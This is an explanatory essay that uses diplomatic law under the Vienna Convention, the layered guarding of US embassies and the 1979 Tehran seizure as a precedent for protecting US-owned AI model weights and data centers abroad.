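# Embassy security under the Vienna Convention as a precedent for US-controlled AI model weights and compute abroad

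## What the Vienna Convention promises, and what AI assets abroad are

An embassy is one government's office in another country. The rules for protecting it come mainly from a United Nations treaty, the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961). The country that sends the diplomats is the sending state, and the country where the embassy stands is the host state (the treaty's "receiving State"). The host state promises to keep its police out of the building and to take steps to protect it from everyone else.

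US companies now keep trained AI models, and the data centers that run them, in other countries. Like an embassy, such a site is policed by a foreign government, and its owners depend on that government for much of its security. But no known agreement gives a privately owned US data center the status of an embassy, so the embassy cases are evidence of how host governments keep their promises of protection under strain, not of what they legally owe a data center.

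States signed the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* on 18 April 1961, and it entered into force three years later. The United Nations' treaty record lists 193 parties, nearly every state. In a 2009 introduction to the Convention, the international lawyer Eileen Denza attributes its success partly to reciprocity. Every state is both a host and a sender, so a government that mistreats a foreign embassy puts its own diplomats abroad at risk. Denza describes those diplomats as "in a sense hostages". Whether anything similar restrains a country that hosts American data centers depends on what that country has at stake in the United States.

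### Whose ground an embassy stands on

A US embassy stands on the host country's territory, although many people believe it is American soil. Kathey-Lee Galvin, a State Department officer in Haiti, was severely injured when the 2010 earthquake destroyed the house the department had leased for Galvin's family. US law bars claims against the government for injuries "arising in a foreign country", and Galvin argued that housing under the embassy's control fell outside that phrase. In *Kathey-Lee Galvin and Blaise Pellegrin v. United States of America*, on FindLaw, a federal appeals court disagreed in 2017, citing Article 21 of the Convention, under which the host helps the sending state find premises "on its territory", meaning the host's. A District of Columbia court had already applied the same rule to foreign embassies in Washington in *Fatemi v. United States*, on Justia, and added that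 local police may enter to deal with an offense if nobody invokes the embassy's privilege.

An arbitration tribunal has since reached the same conclusion in an investment dispute, which Beichen Ding describes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Is an Embassy "Territory"?* (2026). Spentech, a Kenyan builder working on the United Arab Emirates' embassy in Mogadishu, brought a claim under an investment treaty that covered only investments in the Emirates' territory. The tribunal held that an embassy in Somalia does not count as Emirati territory. Ding traces the opposite idea to early writers such as Grotius, who treated an ambassador as legally outside the host's territory.

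The International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, drafted the Convention. It considered that older theory but chose a different one to settle doubtful points, and gave its reasons in *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities with commentaries* (1958). Where practice was unclear, the Commission asked what a mission needs to do its work, while keeping in mind that the mission also represents its state. Protection therefore follows the building's diplomatic function, and the land stays under local property law. If the host wants to widen a road across the embassy's garden, inviolability may let the sending state refuse, but in the Commission's view the sending state has a moral duty to cooperate.

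An embassy is safe from the host country's police because the host has promised to stay out. An AI data center abroad would need its own promise from the host, and describing the site as American territory would not provide one.

### Article 22, clause by clause

The first of Article 22's three paragraphs makes the premises of the mission inviolable, so agents of the host state may not enter unless the head of the mission consents. Denza reads this rule as having no exceptions, even for emergencies or abuse of the building. *The Duty to Protect Diplomatic and Consular Premises* (Opinio Juris, 2012) compares it with the weaker protection for consulates, whose separate 1963 treaty lets the host state assume consent when a fire or other disaster calls for prompt action. The embassy rule also bars the delivery of court papers. According to the Commission, handing over a summons at the door infringes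 the respect due to the mission, even if the process server does not step inside.

Hosts have honored this rule even after serious crimes. In the 1980s someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot dead a policewoman. Britain broke off relations, and everyone in the building left the country under immunity. Other governments have shown less restraint. In April 2024 Ecuador arrested its former vice-president Jorge Glas, who had been living in Mexico's embassy in Quito since December. According to BusinessLIVE's *Mexico fails to get measures against Ecuador at World Court* (2024), Mexico accused Ecuador of breaking international law by breaching the embassy, and each country sued the other.

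The second paragraph gives the host a "special duty" to take "all appropriate steps" to protect the premises against intrusion or damage, and to prevent disturbance of the mission's peace or harm to its dignity. The treaty does not define "appropriate steps", but under the Commission's commentary the host must at least take special measures beyond those it normally takes to keep public order.

Nor does the paragraph guarantee a result. Opinio Juris, writing the day after the September 2012 attacks on US missions in Cairo and Benghazi, called the duty "one of effort, not result". An embassy can burn and the host may still have kept the treaty, if it did what the circumstances called for. A much smaller incident shows how lawyers apply the test. Early on 27 February 2018 four people threw bottles of paint at the Turkish embassy in Berlin and escaped behind a smoke bomb, taking the police guards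 by surprise. Talmon (2018), in *Paint bomb attack on Turkish embassy in Berlin*, worked through Germany's position:

- Germany could argue that it had met its duty by posting guards at all.
- Turkey would have to prove a lack of due diligence. Germany would not have to prove its innocence.
- Turkey had a case, though. Since its offensive in the Syrian district of Afrin began that January, violent protests by supporters of the Kurdish forces there had multiplied in Germany, and vandals had hit mosques and Turkish community buildings. That record might have required more than the usual guard.

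So the duty grows with the threat the host knows about. If the host falls short, it owes reparation, which according to Talmon may mean an apology, compensation or a guarantee of better protection. Germany usually avoids the argument by voluntarily paying for politically motivated damage to embassies, if the other country does the same. Money would be a poor remedy for a stolen secret, though it works well enough for damage to a building.

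The third paragraph protects the premises, the property inside and the mission's vehicles from search, requisition (taking for public use), attachment (a court's hold on property to secure a claim) and execution (the enforcement of a judgment). During the Commission's discussion, some thought the paragraph redundant, since nobody can search a building without entering it. The Commission kept it to make plain that even a judge's order does not permit entry. A landlord's creditors can still take legal action against the landlord, provided they don't have to enter the mission to do so.

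### Papers, messages and broken relations

Article 24 makes the mission's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", so a file in a courier's pocket has the same protection as one in the embassy safe. The Commission added in its commentary that the host must prevent other people from violating the archives, as well as not violate them itself. It is harder to decide what counts as an archive or as premises, as the case of a Paris mansion shows.

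Article 27 protects a mission's communications. The mission may write home in code, and the host may not open or detain the diplomatic bag even when it suspects abuse. Denza calls secure communication probably the most essential of all the immunities. The one exception is that the mission needs the host's consent to install a wireless transmitter. In 1961 only technically advanced states operated transmitters, and others feared that embassies would broadcast propaganda from buildings the host could not control. The conference settled on requiring consent and dropped wording that might have implied a right of inspection. A government today might be similarly uneasy about a sealed foreign data center on its grid.

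If two states break off relations, or the sending state withdraws its mission, Article 45 requires the host to respect and protect the premises, property and archives, "even in case of armed conflict". The sending state may also entrust the building to another country that the host accepts. Mexico, which had cut ties with Ecuador after the Glas arrest, asked the International Court of Justice for emergency measures to protect its embassy. Ecuador gave assurances that it said covered the same obligations as Article 45. The court presumed that Ecuador would keep them in good faith, stressed their importance while Mexico emptied the embassy, and declined to order the measures (International Court of Justice, 2024).

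### Weights and compute

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, defines parameters in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) as the learned values that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and model weights as a subset of them. Security writers use "weights" more loosely for all the learned numbers. The research organization RAND uses the word that way in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and treats the weights as the thing most worth stealing, because they condense all the data, research and computing time that went into the model.

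Model weights are attractive to steal because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Those models are several generations old and the prices are out of date, but the figures illustrate the gap. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might work out from the weights, and enough chips to run the model. The thief also escapes the restrictions and monitoring that the developer imposes on customers.

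Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The owner also cannot make the contents secret again, and RAND counts at least one leading model of its time that leaked irreversibly. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) run to terabytes, which helps the defender because someone may notice that much data leaving a building. Know-how is even harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of the methods behind a model.

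Compute is the chips, servers and power used to train or run models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many calculations at once. Operators mount them in metal racks with ordinary processors and memory, and a large data center holds thousands. Nobody can copy a chip, and an owner will notice when a hall of them stops working. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper of a project that Google's philanthropic arm supports, notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. Some chips are also easier to steal than others. A single Nvidia H100 is small enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

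What a foreign site has to lose depends on its work.

Training produces a model's weights by exposing the model to enormous amounts of data. It is often the stage that needs the most computing power. It can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity, because no customer is waiting for an answer.

Storage means keeping the finished file. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, most weights are in data centers, but some are still on researchers' own laptops.

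Inference is the use of a trained model to answer queries. Companies like to run it near their customers, who notice delay. The machines that answer the queries need the weights, so running inference abroad means having the weights there too. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for this work that could withstand the most advanced state attackers, with strict internal partitions and links that carry data in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response, not for general commerce.

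Even the US government's guidance for these buildings is unfinished. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the standards agency NIST, divides a data center's computing environment into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to separate work. An embassy's security officer worries about much the same things.

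### Why US firms build abroad

Part of the reason is that building data centers in the United States is difficult. A large AI data center can need gigawatts of electricity, the output of a big power station or more, and in some parts of the country a grid connection takes years. Brookings also cites slow permits, shortages of equipment and skilled labor, and local anger over power prices, water and land. Some counties have already halted new data centers, and bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in several legislatures. But the case for building abroad is not overwhelming, because by Brookings' own account the United States still gets power to new sites faster than most countries, and developers are building private power plants beside their data centers to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

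Other governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies, and the Gulf states can also invest sovereign wealth in the AI companies' projects. Foreign customers want fast responses. Washington has also encouraged the move. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exporting America's "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to allied countries. Executive Order 14320 calls for companies to submit proposals covering the whole package, as elsiejang1's newsletter post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* describes.

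### Five dangers

The embassy cases test five dangers, and weights and chips face all of them.

A host state may seize an ordinary data center or use its law to compel the owner, both of which Article 22 forbids for an embassy. Brookings warns that even close allies may have powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates.

A host may also be willing to protect the site but too weak to do so. The "effort, not result" standard is least reassuring in this case, because a government that did all it could may owe nothing for the loss.

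Attackers can steal covertly without forcing their way into a data center. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists attackers who read secrets from a chip's electrical emissions, tamper with cables or cooling equipment before installation, or send the weights out through the network that administrators use to manage the machines. Covert theft mainly threatens the weights.

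A mob first threatens an embassy's building and the people in it. Embassies draw crowds because they represent a foreign government's policies. Völkerrechtsblog's *Protecting the VIP (Very Important Premises) at All Costs* (2025) gives the US, French and British embassies in the Democratic Republic of Congo in January 2025 as examples. The host state must protect the mission while respecting the right to protest. An American-branded data center could become a similar target, though most opposition to data centers in the United States so far has been about electricity and water.

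The last danger is attack by a third state, neither host nor sender. Article 22 places duties only on the host, and the Convention's article on third states covers diplomats, bags and messages in transit, not missile attacks. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026, and Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of compute.

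## Who guards a US embassy

The Vienna Convention makes the host state responsible for protecting a US embassy, so the host's police are the first layer of security. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Handbook* (2001), a rulebook for American posts abroad, repeats that duty and treats the host's support as a significant factor in how many of its own guards a mission needs. Because some hosts cannot provide enough protection and others are not fully committed to providing it, US missions add their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Securing U.S. Diplomatic Facilities and Personnel Abroad* (2014), a background paper for Congress, lists armed agents, hardened buildings, local guards and sometimes Marines.

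The regional security officer at each post runs these layers and advises the chief of mission, who is usually the ambassador. The officer is a special agent of Diplomatic Security, the State Department's security bureau. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service counted nearly 800 of these agents in security offices at more than 250 posts, or about three per post. Contractors made up roughly 90% of the bureau's workforce of more than 34,000, so much of a security officer's job is directing them.

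| Who, from the street inward | Who pays | Who directs them | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host police | Host state, sometimes with a US stipend | Host state | Under host law |
| Host police units that the US trains (SPEAR) | Host state, with US stipends and equipment | Host police, with a US-supplied mentor | Under host law |
| Local guard force | United States, usually through a contractor | Regional security officer | Only where host law and the chief of mission allow |
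| Marine Security Guards | United States | Regional security officer, under the chief of mission | Armed, under US command |
| Diplomatic Security agents | United States | Chief of mission and the bureau | Armed, under US command |

### Host police

The security officer cannot give orders to the police outside the gate, but can find out what to expect of them. The State Department wants the officer to know how many police the host assigns, where they stand, what arms they carry, who supervises them and what hours they work. The mission must also work out how long the police would take to arrive in an emergency and whether that is fast enough, since everything inside the gate has to hold at least until they arrive.

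The United States protects foreign missions on its own soil, so some governments may want a matching favor in return for providing extra police at a US embassy. If a host seems likely to ask for one, the embassy must consult Washington before requesting more police. The State Department also allows missions to give host units a stipend, food or shelter where custom or circumstances require it.

Under US policy, the host government is solely responsible if its forces injure someone or fail to act, and the State Department wants the written agreement to include that point. A company arranging police cover for a data center abroad could ask for the same clause, but it could not offer the host government protection in return.

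### The local guard force

The next people a visitor meets are usually local guards. The State Department wants them stationed as the first barrier so they can raise the alarm early and deter or fend off an attack. Most of their work is routine, such as checking visitors and packages, searching vehicles for explosives, walking the perimeter and dealing with visa applicants who react badly to a refusal. Some guards protect diplomats' homes, and at dangerous posts an armed mobile force may respond to alarms.

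Other staff do surveillance detection, looking for people who are watching the mission to plan an attack. The State Department does not normally expect host forces to meet its standards in this area, but the host government must agree before the work starts.

The State Department requires a post to seek guards from the host government first. If the host cannot supply enough, the post should hire a professional security company. Diplomatic Security will consider letting the mission employ guards directly, under what it calls personal service agreements, only when both options are clearly unworkable. For controlling access and inspecting visitors, however, the department wants host forces used only when neither contract guards nor direct employees are an option.

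The preference for contractors comes from a general federal policy of buying services that private firms can supply, not from a finding that contractors guard embassies better. A mission can employ guards directly if no firm is capable, if hiring one would cause unacceptable delay, or if direct employment would be substantially cheaper. Some host governments ban private security companies, so missions there also have to employ guards directly. A mission that does this selects, trains, supervises and disciplines every guard itself. Contracts were the norm in 2001, and the Congressional Research Service reports that 104 posts had active local guard contracts in August 2011.

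A post must also formally notify the host government before it creates its own guard force to protect its staff, homes and buildings. It does not have to give notice for guards who work only inside the perimeter, such as those at a metal detector in the lobby. In some countries the local guards of a large mission are a substantial private force, so the department also wants host officials to know the force's size and purpose.

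The regional security officer has day-to-day authority over the guards even when a contractor employs them. Under model orders from the State Department, nobody may change the guards' general instructions without the officer's written permission.

The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Handbook* (2006) kept the 2001 wording on Diplomatic Security's general responsibility, but the department may have changed the order of preference or the exceptions since these rules were written. The broad arrangement lasted until at least 2014, when the Congressional Research Service described an outer layer of host forces, contract guards or both.

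### Arms and vetting

Whether a local guard carries a gun depends heavily on the host. Many governments dislike weapons in the hands of anyone but their own police and soldiers, and the State Department warns that some forbid armed guards outright. Its guidance gives examples by type of rule, without naming countries:

- A host may reserve certain weapons or calibers for its army.
- It may require a license and its own firearms training for each armed guard.
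- It may regulate concealed weapons, which matters for the rare surveillance detection team that needs them.
- Its liability law may decide who pays if a guard shoots the wrong person.

The limits go beyond guns, since most countries also restrict other categories of guard equipment, according to the State Department.

Embassy guards must follow American rules as well as the host country's. The chief of mission must approve the policy on armed guards and each request for weapons. Heavy-caliber and automatic weapons usually go only to bodyguards or to posts under high threat. An armed contract guard must qualify as a "marksman" under State Department standards that depend on the weapon, the post and host law. The federal contracting rule similarly allows only the chief of mission or the regional military commander to authorize a contractor's weapons, according to a summary by SamSearch, a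 commercial site for government contractors.

The State Department expects guards to resist an attack, but where local law bars them from carrying guns, they can do little against gunmen beyond closing the gate and sounding the alarm. A data center's guards would probably face the same laws, and a private company would have no ambassador to argue for an exception.

Guards also need vetting, which has sometimes been poor. The embassy in Kabul had one of the largest guard contracts, and by February 2014 the State Department had spent about $224 million under it on the security firm Aegis, according to POGO (2014), a watchdog group. That April the contract required 933 workers for the embassy and other US facilities in the city, 880 of them on guard duty. Auditors from the department's inspector general found that contractors in Kabul could not show that "guards are properly vetted". The Washington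 Examiner's *Probe exposes sloppy management by security firm guarding U.S. Embassy in Kabul* reported that some guards appeared to lack security clearances and that others did not seem to have worked hours the government had paid for.

The State Department's inspector general also examined vetting more widely in 2014. The public version of its *Audit of Contractor Compliance With and Department of State Oversight* redacts the recommendations, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems were. The department carried out the first two recommendations, and the inspector general accepted an alternative to the third.

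A later audit, the State Department OIG's *Audit of Local Guard Force Contractors at Critical- and High-Threat Posts* (2016), was more encouraging about the guards' daily work. Auditors observed guards from four contractors at eight posts and found that they followed more than 90% of their security orders on average, though guards may behave better when auditors are around. The audit also measured only diligence, and a diligent guard can still be disloyal, as the guards who spied in Moscow, Berlin and Oslo showed.

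### Walls and distance

The guards stand outside the perimeter wall, and newer embassies have an empty strip inside it. After the bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, the State Department judged that 195 of its overseas facilities, or 80%, fell short of its security standards. Congress responded in 1999 with two rules for new buildings, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Diplomatic Security and the Role of Congress* (2019). Each building must be at least 100 feet from the edge of the compound, a distance called setback, and the site must have room for all non-military US staff. Setback helps mainly against car and truck bombs, because a blast weakens quickly with distance.

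The department then quickly built more than 100 embassies and consulates from standard plans in small, medium and large sizes. Critics complained that the buildings looked like fortresses. They also said the rules pushed embassies out of city centers, where few large plots were available, and made it harder for diplomats to meet people. In 2010 the department turned to more varied and welcoming designs on urban sites. Some of its security officials then worried that smaller city plots would be riskier and that slower construction would leave staff in unsafe buildings for longer.

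They had reason to worry about delay. By its own count, the State Department completed 111 new facilities between 2000 and 2014, but in July 2013 its acting security chief told senators that buildings at roughly 110 posts still needed replacing.

An embassy needs to receive the public, whereas customers reach a data center over a network. A data center's owner can therefore accept a remote site with a wide empty strip around it more easily than an ambassador can, though the strip would do little against a drone.

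### Marines and the locked rooms

Marine Security Guards work mainly inside the embassy. Their job is to protect the mission's people and to prevent the compromise of secret information and equipment, according to the Marine Corps Embassy Security Group's *L.I.N.K.S. for Parents/Extended Family* (2024), a handbook for Marines' families. Until the reforms that followed the 2012 Benghazi attack, protecting secrets took priority over protecting people.

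A typical Marine detachment has a commander and seven guards, who keep a single post staffed around the clock, and even the largest has only 32 Marines. One post needs 168 hours of cover a week, and each guard stands watch for 36 to 42 hours. On those figures, a typical embassy has one or two Marines on watch on an ordinary night, with the rest on call. Day to day, the guards control access to the building, monitor security equipment, inspect offices and secure classified areas.

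In September 2024 the Marine Corps had more than 180 detachments, up from 152 in September 2012, with more than 1,100 guards in over 150 countries. The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) lists 254 diplomatic posts. If each detachment serves one post, around 70 posts have no Marines. The department planned 25 new detachments after Benghazi, but only 10 were for high-risk posts, according to an inspector general's review reported by Claims Journal (2014).

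Civilians command the Marines at an embassy. US law lets the Secretary of the Navy assign them, at the Secretary of State's request, as "custodians" under the mission's senior diplomat. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (2004) makes the regional security officer their immediate operational supervisor. The Marine Corps remains responsible for their training, discipline and administration through nine regional commands, described in a primer by Lieutenant Colonel Frank Chawk, who once led one of them (Chawk, in *The Marine Security Guard Program*). The guards receive military pay, and the same State Department manual has a separate payment policy for posting them to missions.

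The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* calls the most sensitive rooms the Marines protect core areas. Staff there handle intelligence, codes and security equipment, and these rooms get the highest protection in the building. In the less sensitive restricted areas, staff may handle and store classified papers, but may have to hold secret conversations elsewhere if the risk of bugging is high. Local guards and host police have no reason to enter either. Marines hold Top Secret clearances, and some missions also use American civilian guards with clearances.

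This grading would carry over to model weights more directly than any other part of embassy practice. An operator could let local staff run the perimeter, the cooling and the power, but keep the machines that hold the weights behind a door only a few vetted people can open. But unlike an embassy's files, those machines need regular repairs by a technician.

### Police units the US trains

In 2014 Diplomatic Security set up the Special Program for Embassy Augmentation and Response (SPEAR) to strengthen the host forces that would come to an embassy's aid. The United States selects and trains local police officers for SPEAR units, lends them vehicles, helmets and vests, and pays them stipends on top of the host's commitment, but it does not command the units. A full-time mentor, employed by a US contractor, works with each unit under the regional security officer. In return, the host signs an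 agreement to give the unit no other duties.

The State Department OIG's *Inspection of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's Special Program for Embassy Augmentation* (2021) found that the program had 13 units in 12 countries, all in Africa except Iraq. The program cost about $33 million a year, or roughly $2.5 million per unit, including support staff in Virginia. Twelve of the units serve as quick reaction forces, while the one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo provides only bodyguards.

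The inspectors judged that 12 of the 13 units had improved the host's ability to respond. In March 2017 gunmen attacked a European Union site two blocks from the US embassy in Bamako, Mali. Eight members of the local unit, who witnesses said arrived within 10 minutes, secured the site and treated a shooting victim. In January 2019 the Nairobi unit joined the fight against al-Shabaab gunmen at a hotel and office complex and killed at least two of them. Two members of the unit were badly wounded, and a colleague used American medical training and equipment to help save them.

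These cases are better evidence than the favorable opinions in the same inspection, which came largely from staff who ran or supported the program. Still, neither attack was on a US embassy. The cases show that the units can move quickly and fight, but not how a unit would act if its own government were reluctant to help the Americans.

Other findings were less flattering:

- The Mauritanian unit performed poorly after $3.6 million of spending, but the bureau had no procedure for ending it until the inspection was under way.
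- The department had lent about 47 vehicles and correctly recorded only 16 of them.
- None of the 253 drivers had taken the required safety course.
- Nine units should have begun moving to their embassies' management after three or four years. None had, and senior officials thought the deadline unrealistic.

The department also suspended plans for units in Algeria and Burundi because the host governments would not cooperate enough. SPEAR can help a government that lacks skill or equipment, but it is much less useful if that government is unwilling. Diplomats depend on SPEAR where it works. In *Mali's SPEAR Team*, published by the diplomats' professional association, AFSA, Ambassador Hankins said parts of the mission "couldn't function without SPEAR".

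A company could fund a similar police unit for a data center, with the host country's consent. There is no evidence from SPEAR that the company could later withdraw its support, because the American mentors and money were still in place after several years.

### What it costs

Congress pays for most of the American layers through two accounts. One covers security operations and is Diplomatic Security's main source of money, and the other covers the construction and upkeep of buildings. Together they received $5.77 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). That averages about $23 million for each of 254 posts, but the distribution is very uneven. Security in Iraq accounts for $558 million, or 18% of Diplomatic Security's $3.16 billion share.

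The administration has requested $6.11 billion for fiscal year 2027, and the House has passed a bill with slightly more. A stopgap law keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until December 11, 2026. These sums also pay for less visible work, such as computer security and emergency medicine. They don't include what host governments spend on police. Diplomatic Security protects more than 70,000 US government staff from over 25 agencies.

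Spending on embassy security has tended to jump after an attack and fall in quiet years. It rose after the Beirut bombings of 1983 and 1984, then fell sharply in the 1990s. A State Department review board suggested that the cuts had helped leave the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania vulnerable to the 1998 bombings. An AI company might be tempted to make similar cuts in a country where nothing has gone wrong yet.

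### If the police do not come

These defenses delay attackers, but observers cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that no building, however well fortified, can hold off a mob for long without help from the host's forces. A typical embassy has only eight Marines, its local guards may be unarmed, and a crowd can return the next day. The host's police matter even in a brief riot, like the one in March 2026 when demonstrators smashed windows at the US consulate in Karachi and clashed with security forces (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026).

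The United States can send reinforcements. Diplomatic Security can send mobile teams from Washington, and the Marine Corps keeps a specially trained unit in Virginia for posts under increased threat. In an extreme case, a regional military commander can send combat-equipped Marines. Where the host cannot or will not provide enough security, Diplomatic Security agents lead teams of contractors hired through the State Department's Worldwide Protective Services program, according to the State Department OIG. But reinforcements need warning, transport and somewhere to land, and they may arrive after a sudden attack is over.

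The safer course is to leave early. With Washington's approval, a chief of mission can let families and non-essential staff leave voluntarily. If staff no longer seem safe, the chief of mission or the Secretary of State can order all non-emergency staff to leave. The State Department can also close posts temporarily, as it did with 19 embassies and consulates in August 2013 after intelligence warnings. Leaving protects people but gives up the building. A data center's owners could also evacuate their staff, and perhaps erase the weights first, but they would have to abandon most of the chips to intruders.

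## Tehran, 1979: the host state sides with the intruders

When an armed group took the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, the Iranian police outside made no visible effort to stop it. Within two weeks Iran's leaders had approved the seizure and made it state policy to hold the diplomats hostage. *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the International Court of Justice's judgment in the case the United States brought against Iran, gives a detailed account. Iran refused to take part, and the United States had lost access to its staff and files, so the court relied heavily on press reports and American statements. But it sent this material to the Iranian government, which never disputed the facts.

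### Two occasions when protection worked

On the morning of 14 February 1979, soon after the fall of the Shah's last government, an armed group seized the embassy and took 70 people prisoner, including the ambassador. Two people associated with the staff died. In little more than an hour, a deputy prime minister, Ebrahim Yazdi, arrived with a contingent of Revolutionary Guards, the new regime's armed force, who put down the attack and returned the compound to the Americans. Prime Minister Mehdi Bazargan later wrote to express regret, offer to pay for the damage and say that Iran had made arrangements to prevent another attack.

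In October, as the United States considered admitting the deposed Shah for medical treatment, American officials feared that doing so would provoke another attack on the embassy. On 21 October the chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs a mission when there is no ambassador, told Bazargan and Yazdi of the decision to admit him and asked for protection. Yazdi, by then foreign minister, promised it that day and again the next, when the Shah arrived in the United States. On 31 October the national police commander told the embassy's security officer that the police had orders to protect the staff fully.

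The police kept that promise the following day, when about 5,000 demonstrators came to the embassy. The usual guard was 10 to 15 uniformed policemen, with Revolutionary Guards nearby. Iranian radio told people to stay away, and the police chief visited in person. The embassy told Washington it was confident it could get more protection if needed. Based on its record up to that evening, Iran seemed both able and willing to protect the building.

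### The seizure

Three days later, at about 10:30 a.m., several hundred armed people broke away from a demonstration of roughly 3,000 and forced their way into the compound. They called themselves Muslim Student Followers of the Imam's Policy. The International Court of Justice cited reports that the Iranian security men simply disappeared.

The attackers soon held the ground floor of the main building, but steel doors kept them from the upper floor for more than two hours, and they needed another hour to take the main vault. During the assault, staff repeatedly telephoned the foreign ministry, where the chargé d'affaires, who was already there with two colleagues, asked for help in person. American officials also appealed to Iran's chargé in Washington. The doors and walls delayed the attackers for about three hours, more than twice as long as help had taken to arrive in February.

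When Revolutionary Guards finally came, they did not try to clear the building. Their commander described the task as protecting "the safety of both the hostages and the students". The next morning militants also took the US consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz, which had been closed since attacks in February. The three Americans at the foreign ministry could not safely leave, and Iran's next foreign minister warned that he would be the first to demand their arrest and trial if they did.

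### From failing to protect to taking part

The court divided these events into the attack and the occupation that followed, because Iran's responsibility was different in each.

The court did not find that Iran had ordered the attack. Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, had urged students on 1 November to "expand with all their might their attacks" against the United States and Israel. The court thought that reading this as an instruction to invade the embassy would go too far, and the militants claimed credit for the plan. Khomeini reportedly telephoned to congratulate them on the evening of the attack, but this did not change its unofficial origin.

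Iran was still responsible for failing to stop it. The court found that on 4 November the Iranian authorities:

- knew that the treaties obliged them to protect the embassy;
- knew from the calls for help that they had to act urgently;
- had the means to act;
- completely failed to do so.

The third finding separates Tehran from cases in which a host is willing to protect an embassy but too weak to do so. It rested mainly on how Iran had acted in other incidents. Iranian authorities had rescued the same embassy in February. On 5 November, when the Americans were already captive, a group occupied the British embassy, but the authorities let it stay only briefly. The next day Khomeini told the young people occupying Iraq's consulate in Kermanshah to leave. On 1 January 1980 Iranian forces protected the Soviet embassy from a large mob. A host judged on its effort rather than the result has a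 very poor defense if it tries to protect other embassies but not this one.

On 5 November Yazdi announced that the students' occupation of the embassy "enjoys the endorsement and support of the government". On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the embassy and most of the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the Shah for trial and returned his property to Iran. The International Court of Justice held that this approval and the decision to prolong the occupation made the occupation an act of the Iranian state and the militants its agents.

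As a result, Iran was now breaking more of Article 22. At first it had breached the duty to protect the premises against other people. Once the occupiers counted as its agents, it was also breaching the rules against the host's agents entering or searching the premises, even though its police had not forced their way in. By analogy, if a militia seized a data center without being sent by the government, and the government later used the captured chips, it would find it hard to deny responsibility for the seizure.

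Two of the hostages were private American citizens, not embassy staff. For them the court relied on a 1955 treaty of friendship in which Iran and the United States promised each other's nationals "the most constant protection and security". This part of the judgment is closest to the position of a private company abroad, though not every host country has made such a promise.

### Why the remedy is expulsion

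Iran replied to the court only in two letters from its foreign minister. In both, he called the hostage question a "marginal and secondary aspect" of more than 25 years of American interference, and in the first he alleged that the CIA had taken part in the 1953 coup. Militants and officials also described the embassy as a center of espionage.

The court noted that Iran had offered no evidence for these charges, and held that even proof would not have excused the seizure, because diplomatic law has its own remedies for abuse. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, a host may declare any diplomat *persona non grata* (unwelcome) at any time without giving a reason. The sending state must then recall the diplomat, who otherwise soon loses immunity. If the abuse is widespread, the host can break off relations and require the whole mission to close. Iran had done neither before the attack.

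Article 9 lets a host expel diplomats without explaining why, because it can be hard to tell spying from their job of learning about the host country by lawful means. A host that had to prove espionage might never be able to expel anyone. In return for not needing proof, the host gives up the right to enter the embassy to look for it. The only exception the court mentioned was that police may briefly arrest a diplomat caught committing an assault or other offense, to prevent the crime.

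The International Court of Justice called these remedies "entirely efficacious", which is fair when the problem is a person who wants to keep immunity, but less convincing when the host wants something inside the building, such as a fugitive or a file. A host that suspected a foreign data center of harboring spies could expel the staff and still worry about the machines. An agreement modeled on the court's reasoning might let the host order the owner to shut down the site and take the equipment home, but bar the host from opening the equipment.

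### What the ruling changed

The court's orders had no immediate effect. On 15 December 1979, while the case was pending, it ordered Iran to return the embassy and release the hostages. Iran's foreign minister publicly rejected the order the next day. In the final judgment of 24 May 1980, the judges voted 13 to 2 that Iran had broken its obligations. All 15 agreed that Iran must free the hostages at once, but it held them for almost eight more months.

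The United States also put pressure on Iran outside the court. It stopped buying Iranian oil and froze Iran's large official deposits in American banks, including their foreign branches. It sought economic sanctions at the UN Security Council, but a veto blocked them. On 7 April 1980 it broke off diplomatic relations. That month President Carter sent a military rescue mission, which failed after equipment broke down and two aircraft collided in the desert, killing eight servicemen. The judges, who were drafting their decision at the time, criticized the raid as likely to undermine respect for the judicial process but did not rule on whether it was legal.

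Algeria mediated the bargain that ended the crisis. In the Algiers Accords of January 1981, the United States agreed to release frozen Iranian assets. About $8 billion was transferred, much of it to repay loans from American and other banks. The two sides also set up a tribunal in The Hague for other claims between them. The last 52 hostages left Iran on 20 January, after 444 days in captivity.

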